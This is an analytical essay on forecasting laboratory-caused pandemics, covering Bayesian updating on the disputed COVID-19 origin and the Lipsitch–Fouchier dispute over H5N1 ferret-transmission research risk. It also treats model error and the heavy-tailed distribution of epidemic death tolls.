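Fixing the policy for each origin in advance guards against solution aversion and against its opposite, raising one's credence to justify a policy one already wanted. An official would write down the losses under each origin and work out the threshold before looking at the probability. Uhlmann and Cohen found support for this kind of commitment in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), an experiment on hiring a police chief. Participants who saw the applicants first tended to decide that whatever strengths the man had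 were the ones that mattered. When participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. The experiment concerned prejudice in hiring, not estimates of risk, but the temptation is similar. An official who sets the threshold at 0.2 and then moves it to 0.5 on learning that the credence is 0.4 ought to have a reason that would have been just as good before they learned the credence.

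**Using opposed analysts with neutral judges** takes the decision away from people with a stake in it, as the Rootclaim debate did. The method works best when both sides can examine the same data. Kahneman reported that happiness stops rising with income beyond a certain point, while Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. With Mellers as the neutral party, they re-analysed Killingsworth's data together and agreed in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that happiness flattens only among the unhappiest fifth of people and keeps rising for the rest. Analysts of COVID-19's origin have no complete set of records to re-analyse, so judges can expose a bad argument but may still not be able to settle the question. Judges also have opinions of their own, so a government using the method would do well to ask for their credences before and after the hearing, and to choose some who start on each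 side.

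## From one disputed outbreak to the chance of the next

Someone who has estimated the probability that the Wuhan outbreak began in a laboratory still has to turn it into a forecast. Laboratory rules can only prevent future accidents, so the people who write them need to estimate how many laboratory-caused pandemics to expect per year. One event of uncertain cause can inform that estimate, and the calculation is simple.

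### Counting a fraction of an event

Suppose that pandemics start in laboratories at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year, and that a forecaster is unsure what λ is. A Gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe that uncertainty. Its parameters, *a* and *b*, work like a record of *a* events in *b* years, and its average is *a*/*b*. A forecaster with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 50 expects about a 1% chance of such a pandemic each year, but is very unsure of that estimate because it rests on the equivalent of only half an event in 50 years.

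The distribution gives each possible rate a weight proportional to λ^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*b*λ). If the rate is λ, the probability of *n* events in *T* years is proportional to λ^*n* × e^(−λ*T*). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(*a* + *n* − 1) × e^(−(*b* + *T*)λ),

which is another Gamma distribution. Updating therefore means adding the new events to the old events and the new years to the old years, and the expected rate becomes (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *T*).

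Engineers use this rule for equipment that rarely fails. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies it to sudden failures of power stations, wind farms and undersea cables. Some of this equipment had no failures in four years of records, so dividing failures by years would give a rate of zero and imply that it never fails. The prior keeps the estimated rate above zero. Anyone who says that a laboratory will never cause a pandemic because none ever has is making the same mistake.

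With a disputed event, the forecaster does not know whether *n* is 1 or 0. If the pandemic began in a laboratory, the expected rate is (*a* + 1)/(*b* + *T*), and if it did not, the rate is *a*/(*b* + *T*). Weighting these by the credence *p* in a laboratory origin gives

*p*(*a* + 1)/(*b* + *T*) + (1 − *p*)*a*/(*b* + *T*) = (*a* + *p*)/(*b* + *T*).

The disputed pandemic counts as a fraction *p* of an event. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with ambiguous inspection reports. Smith, in *Bayesian Inference using Python*, describes a plant whose report listed seven blocked water filters, three of which may not have been fully blocked. Analysts assigned probabilities of 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025 to true counts of four, five, six and seven. The expected count is 4.375, which gives an estimated rate of (0.5 + 4.375) divided by 48,180 hours of operation, or about one blockage per 10,000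 hours.

The period of observation for laboratory-caused pandemics is the 20 years to the end of 2019. The table compares the first forecaster with a more sceptical one, who has *a* = 0.05 and so expected only 0.1% a year beforehand.

| Credence that COVID-19 began in a laboratory | Yearly rate if *a* = 0.5 | Yearly rate if *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 0.21% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 1.36% |
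| 1 | 2.14% | 1.5% |

For the first forecaster, raising the credence in a laboratory origin from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the forecast by 2.3. The chance of at least one laboratory-caused pandemic in the next decade rises from about 8% to 17%. That increase is meaningful, but much smaller than the 81-fold increase in the odds of a laboratory origin suggests. For the sceptic, the same change in credence multiplies the forecast by 6.3.

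Both forecasts rise by 1.14 percentage points, because the event adds the same fraction to the count in each case. The rise matters more to the sceptic, whose forecast was lower to begin with. Proof of a laboratory origin, compared with proof of a natural one, multiplies the expected rate by (*a* + 1)/*a*, which is 3 for the first forecaster and 21 for the sceptic. For a forecaster who also expected 1% a year, but based that on 5 events in 500 years, the factor would be only 1.2.

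The 1977 influenza may also have come from research, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. Suppose the first forecaster's 50 years represent 1950 to 1999, and that they had overlooked 1977. Adding it with a credence of 0.8 raises *a* to 1.3. The forecast is then 2% at a credence of 0.1 for COVID-19 and 3.1% at 0.9, which is 1.6 times as high. A second pandemic caused by research changes the forecast less for people who already accept that research caused one.

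### The credence already contains a rate

The table varies *a* and *p* separately, but a forecaster can't, because the prior odds of a laboratory origin are the ratio of the laboratory rate to the natural rate. Someone who thinks laboratory pandemics are very rare should also find it hard to believe that this outbreak came from a laboratory.

The weights follow from the probability of the observed record, a single pandemic in *T* years, under each origin. Let μ be the natural rate, which we can take as known to keep the algebra short. If the rates are λ and μ, the probability of one laboratory pandemic and no natural one is λ*T* × e^(−λ*T*) × e^(−μ*T*). For one natural pandemic and no laboratory one, μ*T* replaces λ*T*. Averaging over the Gamma distribution for λ and dividing the first by the second leaves

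[*a*/(*b* + *T*)] ÷ μ.

These are the prior odds for the disputed event. The laboratory rate in them is the one the forecaster would hold after 20 years with no laboratory pandemic. If the evidence from Wuhan has a combined likelihood ratio of *K* in favour of a laboratory, then

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *K* × [*a*/(*b* + *T*)] ÷ μ.

Weissman uses a rate of one natural pandemic every 20 years for viruses related to SARS. The first forecaster's laboratory rate is 0.5/70, or 1 in 140 a year, so with Weissman's natural rate the prior odds of a laboratory origin are 1 to 7. The sceptic's prior odds are 1 to 70.

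| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | First forecaster's credence and yearly rate | Sceptic's credence and yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (favours neither origin) | 0.13, 0.89% | 0.01, 0.09% |
| 10 | 0.59, 1.6% | 0.13, 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.93, 2.0% | 0.59, 0.91% |
| 1,000 | 0.99, 2.1% | 0.93, 1.4% |

To reach a credence of 0.9 that a leak occurred, the first forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 63, and the sceptic needs a ratio of 630. The sceptic would learn the most from a confirmed leak but is the hardest to convince that one occurred. With weak evidence their forecasts stay almost ten times apart, while evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 brings them within a factor of 2.3.

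This is less of a problem for the filters in Smith's example, since an inspector can usually tell from a report whether a filter was blocked without knowing how often filters block. The evidence on COVID-19's origin is much weaker, so any conclusion about it depends more on the assumed rates.

A common mistake is to borrow somebody else's credence. The experts surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gave a research accident an average probability of 0.21. If the sceptic puts *p* = 0.21 into the formula, the forecast is 0.37% a year. But that 0.21 includes the experts' assumptions about how often laboratories cause pandemics. If their prior odds were 1 to 7, they judged the evidence to favour a laboratory by a factor of only 1.9. Applying that factor to the sceptic's own prior odds gives a credence of 0.026 and a forecast of 0.11% a year. The survey did not collect the experts'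 prior odds, so nobody can make this correction properly.

It is also a mistake to use the updated rate to reassess the outbreak that produced it. Suppose the first forecaster reaches a credence of 0.9 in a laboratory origin, raises the laboratory rate to 2%, and then uses 2% as the base rate when reconsidering Wuhan. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 25 to 1 with no new evidence, because the forecaster has counted the pandemic twice.

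A low base rate also does not justify dismissing a laboratory origin out of hand. The Insight's *Rare Events Need Different Methods* compares a pandemic to a plane crash. Flying is very safe, but crash investigators do not rule out terrorism just because it is rare. Every cause of a crash is rare, so the relevant comparison is how rare each cause is relative to the others.

### Alexander's case for hardly updating

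In early 2024, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* that the origin of COVID-19 should barely change anyone's forecast. He imagines someone who thinks the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade, which averages to about 21%. If such a pandemic happens that decade, the probability that the 33% figure is right rises to 0.76, and the forecast for the next decade rises to 27.5%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 0.42 and the forecast to 20%. Someone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

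He makes the same argument about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments could have studied how often terrorists struck and how the size of attacks varied, and concluded that an enormous one would come about every 50 years. They could then have chosen a level of spending they would not regret when such an attack came. After the attack, they should have checked their estimates and carried on.

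The argument is sound for the person he describes, but that person has an unusually firm opinion. A Gamma distribution with the same average and spread as his two theories has an *a* of about 3.5 and a *b* of about 160 years. That is as firm as the opinion of someone who has seen three or four laboratory-caused pandemics, which no one has. Another reader of his blog objected that a forecaster should start with a wide range of possible rates, which a single event can change substantially.

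Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to a rate of 1% per decade and only 10% to Alexander's 33%. Their initial forecast is 4.2%. A confirmed laboratory pandemic raises it to 26%, while a decade without one lowers it to 3.2%. These forecasts differ by a factor of eight, so a ban could easily seem justified at 26% and excessive at 3.2%. This calculation and Alexander's both use Bayes' rule correctly, so the disagreement is about how much anyone knew in 2019. One reader thought 20% per decade was far too high a starting point and suggested well under 1%.

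Alexander adds that people should update even less than his figures suggest, because someone who thought a leak very unlikely should need strong evidence to believe in one. In the same way, we need more evidence to believe a report of a UFO than a report of a yellow car. This reasoning has the same circularity, and he warns that although it is mathematically correct, it can easily go wrong. A person who explains away each suspected leak because leaks are rare will never record one, and their estimate of the rate will stay low however many occur.

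### Discovering that the model was wrong

Alexander accepts that some events should change a forecaster's mind a lot, including those that expose a flaw in the forecaster's model and those that the forecaster had thought almost impossible. Risk analysts can test for such events by calculating how probable the data would be under their prior. In *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a course for the American nuclear regulator, Kelly and Smith (2009) consider emergency generators that fail to start about once in 200 attempts across the industry. Given the industry's record, the probability of three failures in 24 attempts at one plant would be about 0.001. They conclude that the data and the prior are inconsistent, and ask whether the industry's record describes this generator and whether its failures are independent.

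The same test works for pandemics. Before observing anything, a forecaster should expect at least one laboratory pandemic in *T* years with probability 1 − [*b*/(*b* + *T*)]^*a*. Over 20 years, this is 15% for the first forecaster and 1.7% for the sceptic. A confirmed leak would not greatly surprise the first forecaster, but the sceptic should both add one to the count and ask what made accidents look so unlikely, such as a belief that all risky work takes place in the safest laboratories.

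The statistician William Briggs, in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, rejects the idea that COVID-19 is a single data point. He writes that most people asked in 2019 about the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory would have answered "How would I know?", and that the meaning of "lab leak" has changed since then as evidence came in. He offers no better forecast, but he is right that many people had no prior for the event to update.

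People also learned facts from the investigation that do not depend on the outbreak's origin. One of Alexander's readers had assumed that scientists did such work only in laboratories of the highest safety level, and said that learning otherwise would have raised their estimate even if COVID-19 had never happened. Such a reader should increase *a* whatever they believe about Wuhan.

### Attention after a disaster

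Even if a confirmed leak would barely change a careful forecast, it could change what governments are able to do. Alexander considers this the best objection to his own argument. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse before the #MeToo campaign, he says, but a public scandal convinced each of them that others would join in if they acted. A proven leak could do the same for people who already want stricter laboratory rules. A column reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Is discovering the true origins of COVID an 'arcane sideshow'?* (2023) makes a similar point about the lessons people would draw. They would tell a story about the threat from nature if a natural origin were proven, and one about human overreach and the urge to cover up mistakes if a leak were proven.

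This is a reason to expect new rules, but not to raise the forecast. If anything, the forecast should fall, because the reaction to an event changes the rate of later ones. Alexander says terrorists struck about as often after 2001 as before. Several readers replied that security was much heavier after 2001, so the similar rate doesn't show that the security was unnecessary. Passengers also stopped cooperating with hijackers. An event can raise the rate if it inspires imitators, but that is hardly a concern with accidents.

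A forecaster cannot assume that laboratories have become safer. Tabarrok complained on Marginal Revolution in March 2025 that biosafety regulation had not changed at all in the five years since the pandemic began.

### Research is growing

The formula assumes that λ stays constant. When it doesn't, an average over past years can badly misstate the present rate. In one of Kelly and Smith's examples, the number of events per year falls from 16 to 2 over seven years, while the exposure time (the time during which events could occur) rises slightly. The average rate over the whole period is almost five times the rate in the final year.

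The trend for laboratories is probably the opposite. Tabarrok estimates that 500 to 1,000 laboratories could make a virus capable of killing 20 million people, and says that the number is growing and the work is getting cheaper. Weissman says there is no useful historical record because such research expanded so recently.

One remedy is to count the amount of research done instead of the years elapsed. Suppose the volume of risky work has doubled every ten years and the danger is proportional to it. The 70 years in the formula then contain about as much research as 14 years at the present level. The first forecaster's rates become 4.2% a year at a credence of 0.1 and 9.8% at 0.9, nearly five times the earlier rates. The ratio between the two is still only 2.3, so the growth of research could matter more to this forecast than the dispute over Wuhan. But the doubling rate is an invented figure,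 and better safety practice could offset part of the growth in danger.

Growth also matters for Tabarrok's claim that a laboratory origin would raise the total risk of a pandemic, not just move it from one source to another. Proof of a leak adds an event to the laboratory count and removes one from the natural count. If both rates are estimated from 70 years of experience, the laboratory rate rises by 1.43 percentage points and the natural rate falls by the same amount, so the total does not change. If the natural rate is estimated from 200 years, it falls by only 0.5 points and the total rises by about 0.9. Tabarrok is therefore right if people know less about laboratory accidents than about spillover, which seems likely given how recent much of the research is.

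Billauer (2023), in *Does It Really Matter How the COVID-19 Pandemic Started?*, calls the debate over the pandemic's origin "a fool's errand" but considers laboratory accidents in general important. A forecaster could apply this view by basing the prior on records of laboratory accidents and infections. Because those records cover many events, the prior would change less each time opinion about Wuhan shifted.

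## Estimating the expected harm

Analysts can use records of laboratory accidents to forecast harm without relying on COVID-19. They multiply the chance that a worker catches an infection, the chance that it then spreads out of control, and the number of people a pandemic would kill. The result is the expected harm from a year of work in one laboratory.

Most published estimates concern a few experiments on H5N1, a bird influenza that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. By 2012, two research groups had made strains that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In 2014, the US government paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Within months, scientists on opposite sides of the debate over this work had published estimates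 of its danger that differed by a factor of millions.

### From one infected worker to a pandemic

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause. It estimated the expected deaths from one laboratory-year of work on an influenza virus likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, the two traits that define a potential pandemic pathogen, and invited others to challenge the numbers.

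They began with US records of accidents involving select agents, the dangerous microbes and toxins whose handling the government regulates. Between 2004 and 2010, four workers in biosafety level 3 laboratories (the second-highest of four levels) caught infections from material they handled. An average of 292 laboratories held select agents over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the infection rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

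Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global epidemic, and an earlier, more detailed simulation gave 10% to 20%. Multiplying the wider range by the 0.2% chance of a worker being infected per laboratory-year gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1% of those infected, for a much weakened strain, and 60%, the death rate among known H5N1 patients, would die. In the original article they put the lowest toll at 2 million, which was an arithmetical slip. Their erratum gives 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The expected harm is then

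0.01% × 20 million = 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year at the low end, and

0.1% × 1.6 billion = 1.6 million at the high end.

The low end of the range combines all the lowest values and the high end combines all the highest, so the truth probably lies somewhere between. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that the whole range might be too high, because laboratories doing this work often exceed level 3 standards and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. They added that it might be too low, because the records came only from the United States and other countries with laxer rules might take up the work.

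### One escape in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015) that average accident rates ignore the precautions at his own facility at Erasmus MC, a medical centre in Rotterdam. He went through the steps of the estimate again and lowered nearly every figure.

None of the four infected American workers had caught a virus, so he used a figure of fewer than one infection instead of four. He also counted people instead of laboratories. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents, for a total of 70,000 person-years, so the infection rate was below 1 in 70,000 per person per year. He divided this by 10 because his staff work through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, train extensively and handle animals in pairs. Vaccination prevents about 65% of influenza infections,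 and he credited prompt antiviral treatment with preventing 80% of the rest. That left a risk of 1 in 10 million per person per year, or 1 in a million per year for the ten people with access combined.

He then reduced the 5% to 60% chance of spread. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed perhaps 100 times less virus, and that quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one at most. He halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets. This left a chance of spread between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Multiplying the higher figure by 1 in a million gives a yearly chance of 3 in 100 billion, or one escape in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, since the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

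Compared like for like, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table divides that gap into its parts.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 | He kept the years of non-viral work in the denominator |
| Ten workers instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | Many people with access seldom enter the laboratory |
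| Better equipment, training and rules | 10 | Nobody has measured this |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | The accident records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | The records include treated workers too |
| Less virus shed | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | It works only if someone notices the infection |
| Adaptation to ferrets | 2 | Nobody can know this before the experiment |

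Fouchier's estimate uses three round factors, 10, 100 and 100, which multiply to 100,000. He described these choices as conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered that the opposite was true, because he had used large factors for effects whose size was unknown.

### Missing denominators

The 2,044 laboratory-years cover work at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4, because the government had not published separate totals. Lipsitch and Inglesby divided the level 3 infections by this combined total and treated the result as a minimum. Fouchier used the same total to calculate a maximum, although he acknowledged that the total was too large for that purpose.

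Zero infections also set a weaker limit on the infection rate than Fouchier supposed. If the true rate is *r* per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in *N* laboratory-years is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. The usual upper limit is therefore 3/*N* instead of 1/*N*. If only 500 of the 2,044 laboratory-years involved viruses at level 3, a record of no infections would be compatible with any rate up to 0.6%, three times the 0.2% that he was trying to reduce.

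The infection rate is even more uncertain when counted per person instead of per laboratory. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work in its own level 3 laboratories, about 1% per full-time worker per year. Four infections among 70,000 people with access is a rate of 0.006%. These two American rates differ by a factor of more than 160, largely because the second includes everyone with permission to enter, even people who hardly ever do. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the hourly figure. Combined with their corrected death tolls, it would imply between 10,000 and 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year. But it rests on three infections in one institution, too few to settle which rate is typical.

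### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying safeguards is valid only if each still works when the others have failed. Most of Fouchier's depend on somebody noticing the exposure, since nobody treats or quarantines a worker who seems well. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that for those Fouchier's two factors of 100 do not apply. If we keep his factor of 2 for adaptation to ferrets, an unnoticed infection has at least a 2.5% chance of spreading. The overall chance is then at least

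0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025,

which is a thousand times his lowest figure of 2.5 in a million. Stricter quarantine would barely change this, because almost all the remaining risk comes from infections that never lead to quarantine.

One in ten is a guess, but unnoticed infections are common enough to matter. A review that both sides cited found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections. Williams and colleagues report that in 2022 the Dutch authorities detected poliovirus in wastewater and traced it to a laboratory worker with no symptoms. That worker was not on Fouchier's staff, but the case shows that someone can unknowingly carry a dangerous virus out of a laboratory, even in a country with good public health services.

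Accidents can also happen outside high-containment laboratories. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three incidents in which staff moved anthrax, Ebola virus or a dangerous bird flu out of such laboratories, believing the material was harmless. Fouchier pointed out that nobody fell ill. But none of the factors in his calculation would protect the people who receive such a sample, because they don't have his vaccines, cabinets or training.

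Fouchier and his critics also disagreed about how deadly an escaped virus would be. He thought the experimental strains would probably be mild in people, because adapting a virus to one species often weakens it in another, and noted that ferrets infected through the air had survived. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that there were only six such ferrets, and that six survivals are compatible with a true death rate as high as 46%. They added that he had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If experimenters' strains are usually harmless to people, the experiments are also less useful for recognising dangerous strains in nature. For example, if only one strain in four were dangerous, the estimated risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials who relied on the results would be responding to harmless viruses three times out of four.

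### Thirty laboratories instead of one

Klotz, in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, published in April 2015, argued that the danger comes from everyone who does the research and not from a single facility. If each laboratory has a yearly chance *p* of letting an infection out, the chance of at least one escape from *n* laboratories in *y* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*ny*).

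Klotz considered the chance of at least one escaped infection from 30 laboratories over 10 years. It is 45% at the CDC rate of 0.2% per laboratory per year, about 6% at a tenth of that rate, and only 0.03% at Fouchier's rate of 1 in a million. He then assumed a 10% chance that an escaped infection starts a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it does. Even at Fouchier's rate, the expected toll was 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no ethics committee would approve a study of human volunteers with 14 potential deaths.

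The estimate of 14 deaths per laboratory per year is 1 in a million × 10% × 140 million, so it does not depend on the number of laboratories. Its size comes almost entirely from the 10% chance of spread. With the higher of Fouchier's own figures for that chance, 3 in 100,000, the expected toll would be about 0.004 deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, complained that Klotz had given no reason for replacing his figure. Klotz did cite published ranges, but those apply to workers without Fouchier's precautions, so he had accepted half of Fouchier's argument and ignored the rest.

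Fouchier also said that only a little over a handful of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safety. The claim about safety matters because one weak laboratory can account for most of the expected infections. If 29 laboratories had his infection rate of 1 in a million and one had the CDC's 0.2%, that one would account for about 99% of the expected infections. An estimate for the best laboratory is therefore a poor guide to a policy that covers all laboratories.

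He called Klotz's figure of 140 million deaths apocalyptic and out of line with past influenza pandemics. Yet the 1918 pandemic killed about 58 million people by a middle estimate, and the same share of today's population would be about 194 million. Modern medicine would probably save many of them, but Klotz's figure is not without precedent.

Fouchier accepted three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's criticisms. His factor of 10 for better safety needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses under study, and safety rules cannot stop someone from stealing a virus. Given these concessions, his estimate of one escape in 33 billion years is no longer defensible, though his laboratory may well be much safer than average.

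### What governments' assessors found

Official estimates can change as much as scientists' estimates. The US Department of Homeland Security first calculated a roughly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease, an infection of livestock, would escape from a planned laboratory in Kansas during its 50-year life. It later cut this to 0.11%, more than 600 times lower. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that a National Research Council committee rejected the new figure because it rested on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and mishandled the way failures depend on each other. Fouchier's critics found the same weaknesses in his calculation.

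Klotz and Sylvester, by contrast, overestimated the risk. They converted the 70% into 2.4% a year, applied it to ten influenza laboratories for ten years and multiplied by a 30% chance of spread, which gave a 27% chance of a pandemic. They called this a worst case but also "not improbable". They applied an accident rate from a huge animal-disease centre to a quite different kind of laboratory, and used the highest value at each step.

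During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health commissioned an independent assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which the government's biosecurity advisers drew on. NSABB (2016) gives the history. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) describes the design of the eight-month study. His team assessed accidents quantitatively and deliberate misuse partly quantitatively, and examined benefits separately. They measured how much the risk changed when researchers worked with a modified influenza virus or coronavirus instead of the natural one.

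Comparing a modified virus with the original avoids much of the dispute over accident rates. If the modification makes the virus three times as likely to spread and twice as deadly, the expected harm is six times greater whether a worker catches an infection once in 500 laboratory-years or once in a million, because the accident rate cancels out. But a regulator deciding whether the work is acceptable also needs to know the expected harm from the original virus, since a sixfold increase hardly matters if that harm is 0.0006 deaths a year but does if it is 2,000.

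In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) explained that he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages of the assessment, so he covered only the biosafety chapter. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), written by Gryphon staff after the study, called for better data and more fundamental research into how to prevent laboratory accidents.

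That research is still scarce. Williams and colleagues count about 69 laboratories at the highest safety level that were working or under construction in 2022, up from a few in the 1980s, and at least 460 at level 3. They cite estimates of about 1.7 known accidental or deliberate exposures a year, though many more go unrecorded. In a forecasting tournament they report, biosecurity experts put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens before 2100 at 3%, and forecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions put it at 1%. Williams and colleagues call all such assessments "extremely tentative" and note that nobody has shown that people can forecast events this rare over such long periods.

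A government that stops calculating because of this uncertainty still has to fund an experiment or refuse it, and either choice implies some view of the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay mainly about artificial intelligence, makes this point with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Rough numbers are useful when people also state how uncertain they are. Leaving out the uncertainty is most dangerous with very small numbers, where it can be far larger than the estimate.

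### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*). The second term of the formula is the contribution of model error. When the first term is tiny, model error can make up nearly the whole total, as it did for the supposed 1 in 10,000 coincidence at the Huanan market.

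Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong, and that if it is wrong the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. The total is

0.999 × 0.00000000003 + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million, which is more than 3,000 times his estimate. Reducing his own figure to one escape in 33 trillion years would leave the total unchanged. The next table varies the chance of error and uses the lowest death toll, 20 million.

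| Chance that Fouchier's argument is wrong | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 33 billion | 0.0006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 |

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error in Fouchier's calculation is too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Fouchier conceded within three months that one of his factors needed further work, so a chance of error of at least 1 in 10 seems reasonable.

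Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory, and the ferret dispute may include all three. Lipsitch and Inglesby's misplaced 2 million was an error of calculation. Fouchier's arithmetic is correct, but his model wrongly treats safeguards as independent. His theory that adaptation to ferrets makes a virus less dangerous to people may be wrong.

Physicists faced the same problem with RHIC, an American particle accelerator. Before it started running, they calculated that the chance of it creating matter that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. They argued partly from the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. After RHIC had run for five years, two researchers noticed that anyone asking about the risk must live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The corrected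 risk was still tiny, but a panel of experts had missed the flaw. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts asked to stop an experiment. A physicist had put the chance of a disaster at a later accelerator below 1 in 10^40, and a judge would do better to ask how likely it was that he had made a mistake.

An error in an estimate as low as 3 in 100 billion matters mainly if the true risk is higher, because the estimate is already close to zero. An error in Lipsitch and Inglesby's much larger figures could matter in either direction. If there were an even chance that their argument was wrong and that the risk was then negligible, their estimate would fall by only half.

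Ord and colleagues argue that their formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them harmless. They say we have no more reason to think that dropping the pencil would destroy the world than that holding on to it would, so the two risks cancel. That reasoning doesn't apply to a ferret laboratory, because there is a known way for its work to start a pandemic. Ord and colleagues also accept that their argument may be wrong. But even someone 90% sure that it is wrong should raise a reported risk of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million, if the formula gives 1 in a million.

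The remedy is either a test or a second argument that does not depend on the first. Fouchier's method gives a rate of one infected worker per million years for a facility like his. Six such facilities would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an infection in 20 years, so a single case would be strong evidence against the method. Finding no infections would be much less informative, because a laboratory with the CDC's rate of 0.2% would usually have none either.

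### Why the average pandemic is so hard to know

Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest death toll is 80 times their lowest, and the formula for expected harm needs the mean. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an escaped virus would kill 1% of the people it infects and a 5% chance that it would kill 60%. The typical outcome is 1%, but the mean is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%,

and three-quarters of that comes from the unlikely case.

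Deaths from past epidemics have a heavy tail, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the total. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, while the mean was 4.9 million. The four deadliest epidemics (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS) caused 82% of all the deaths. Without the Black Death, the mean drops to 3 million.

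An average from a short record of such events will usually be wrong. If there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million people, the true mean is 1 million deaths a year. About 60% of possible 50-year records would contain no pandemic, which would give an average of zero and make the risk look nonexistent. A record with one pandemic would give an average of 2 million, and no 50-year record could give the true mean.

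Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the largest epidemics, in which the share that kill at least *x* people shrinks in proportion to *x*^(−1/*ξ*). They estimated the tail parameter *ξ* at 1.62. Epidemics that kill at least ten times as many people are then only about four times as rare, since 10^(−1/1.62) is about 0.24. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 2.4 times as many expected deaths as the step before. If this pattern continued without limit, the mean death toll would be infinite, as it is for any *ξ* of 1 or more.

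An infinite mean is impossible, because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge this and adjust their curve so that no epidemic can kill more than a population of 7.7 billion. The mean becomes 7 million deaths, more than 40% above the simple average. Most of that mean comes from epidemics deadlier than the Black Death, and no such epidemic has been recorded. The mean would be much lower if something such as isolation or fear stopped epidemics well before they could kill everyone.

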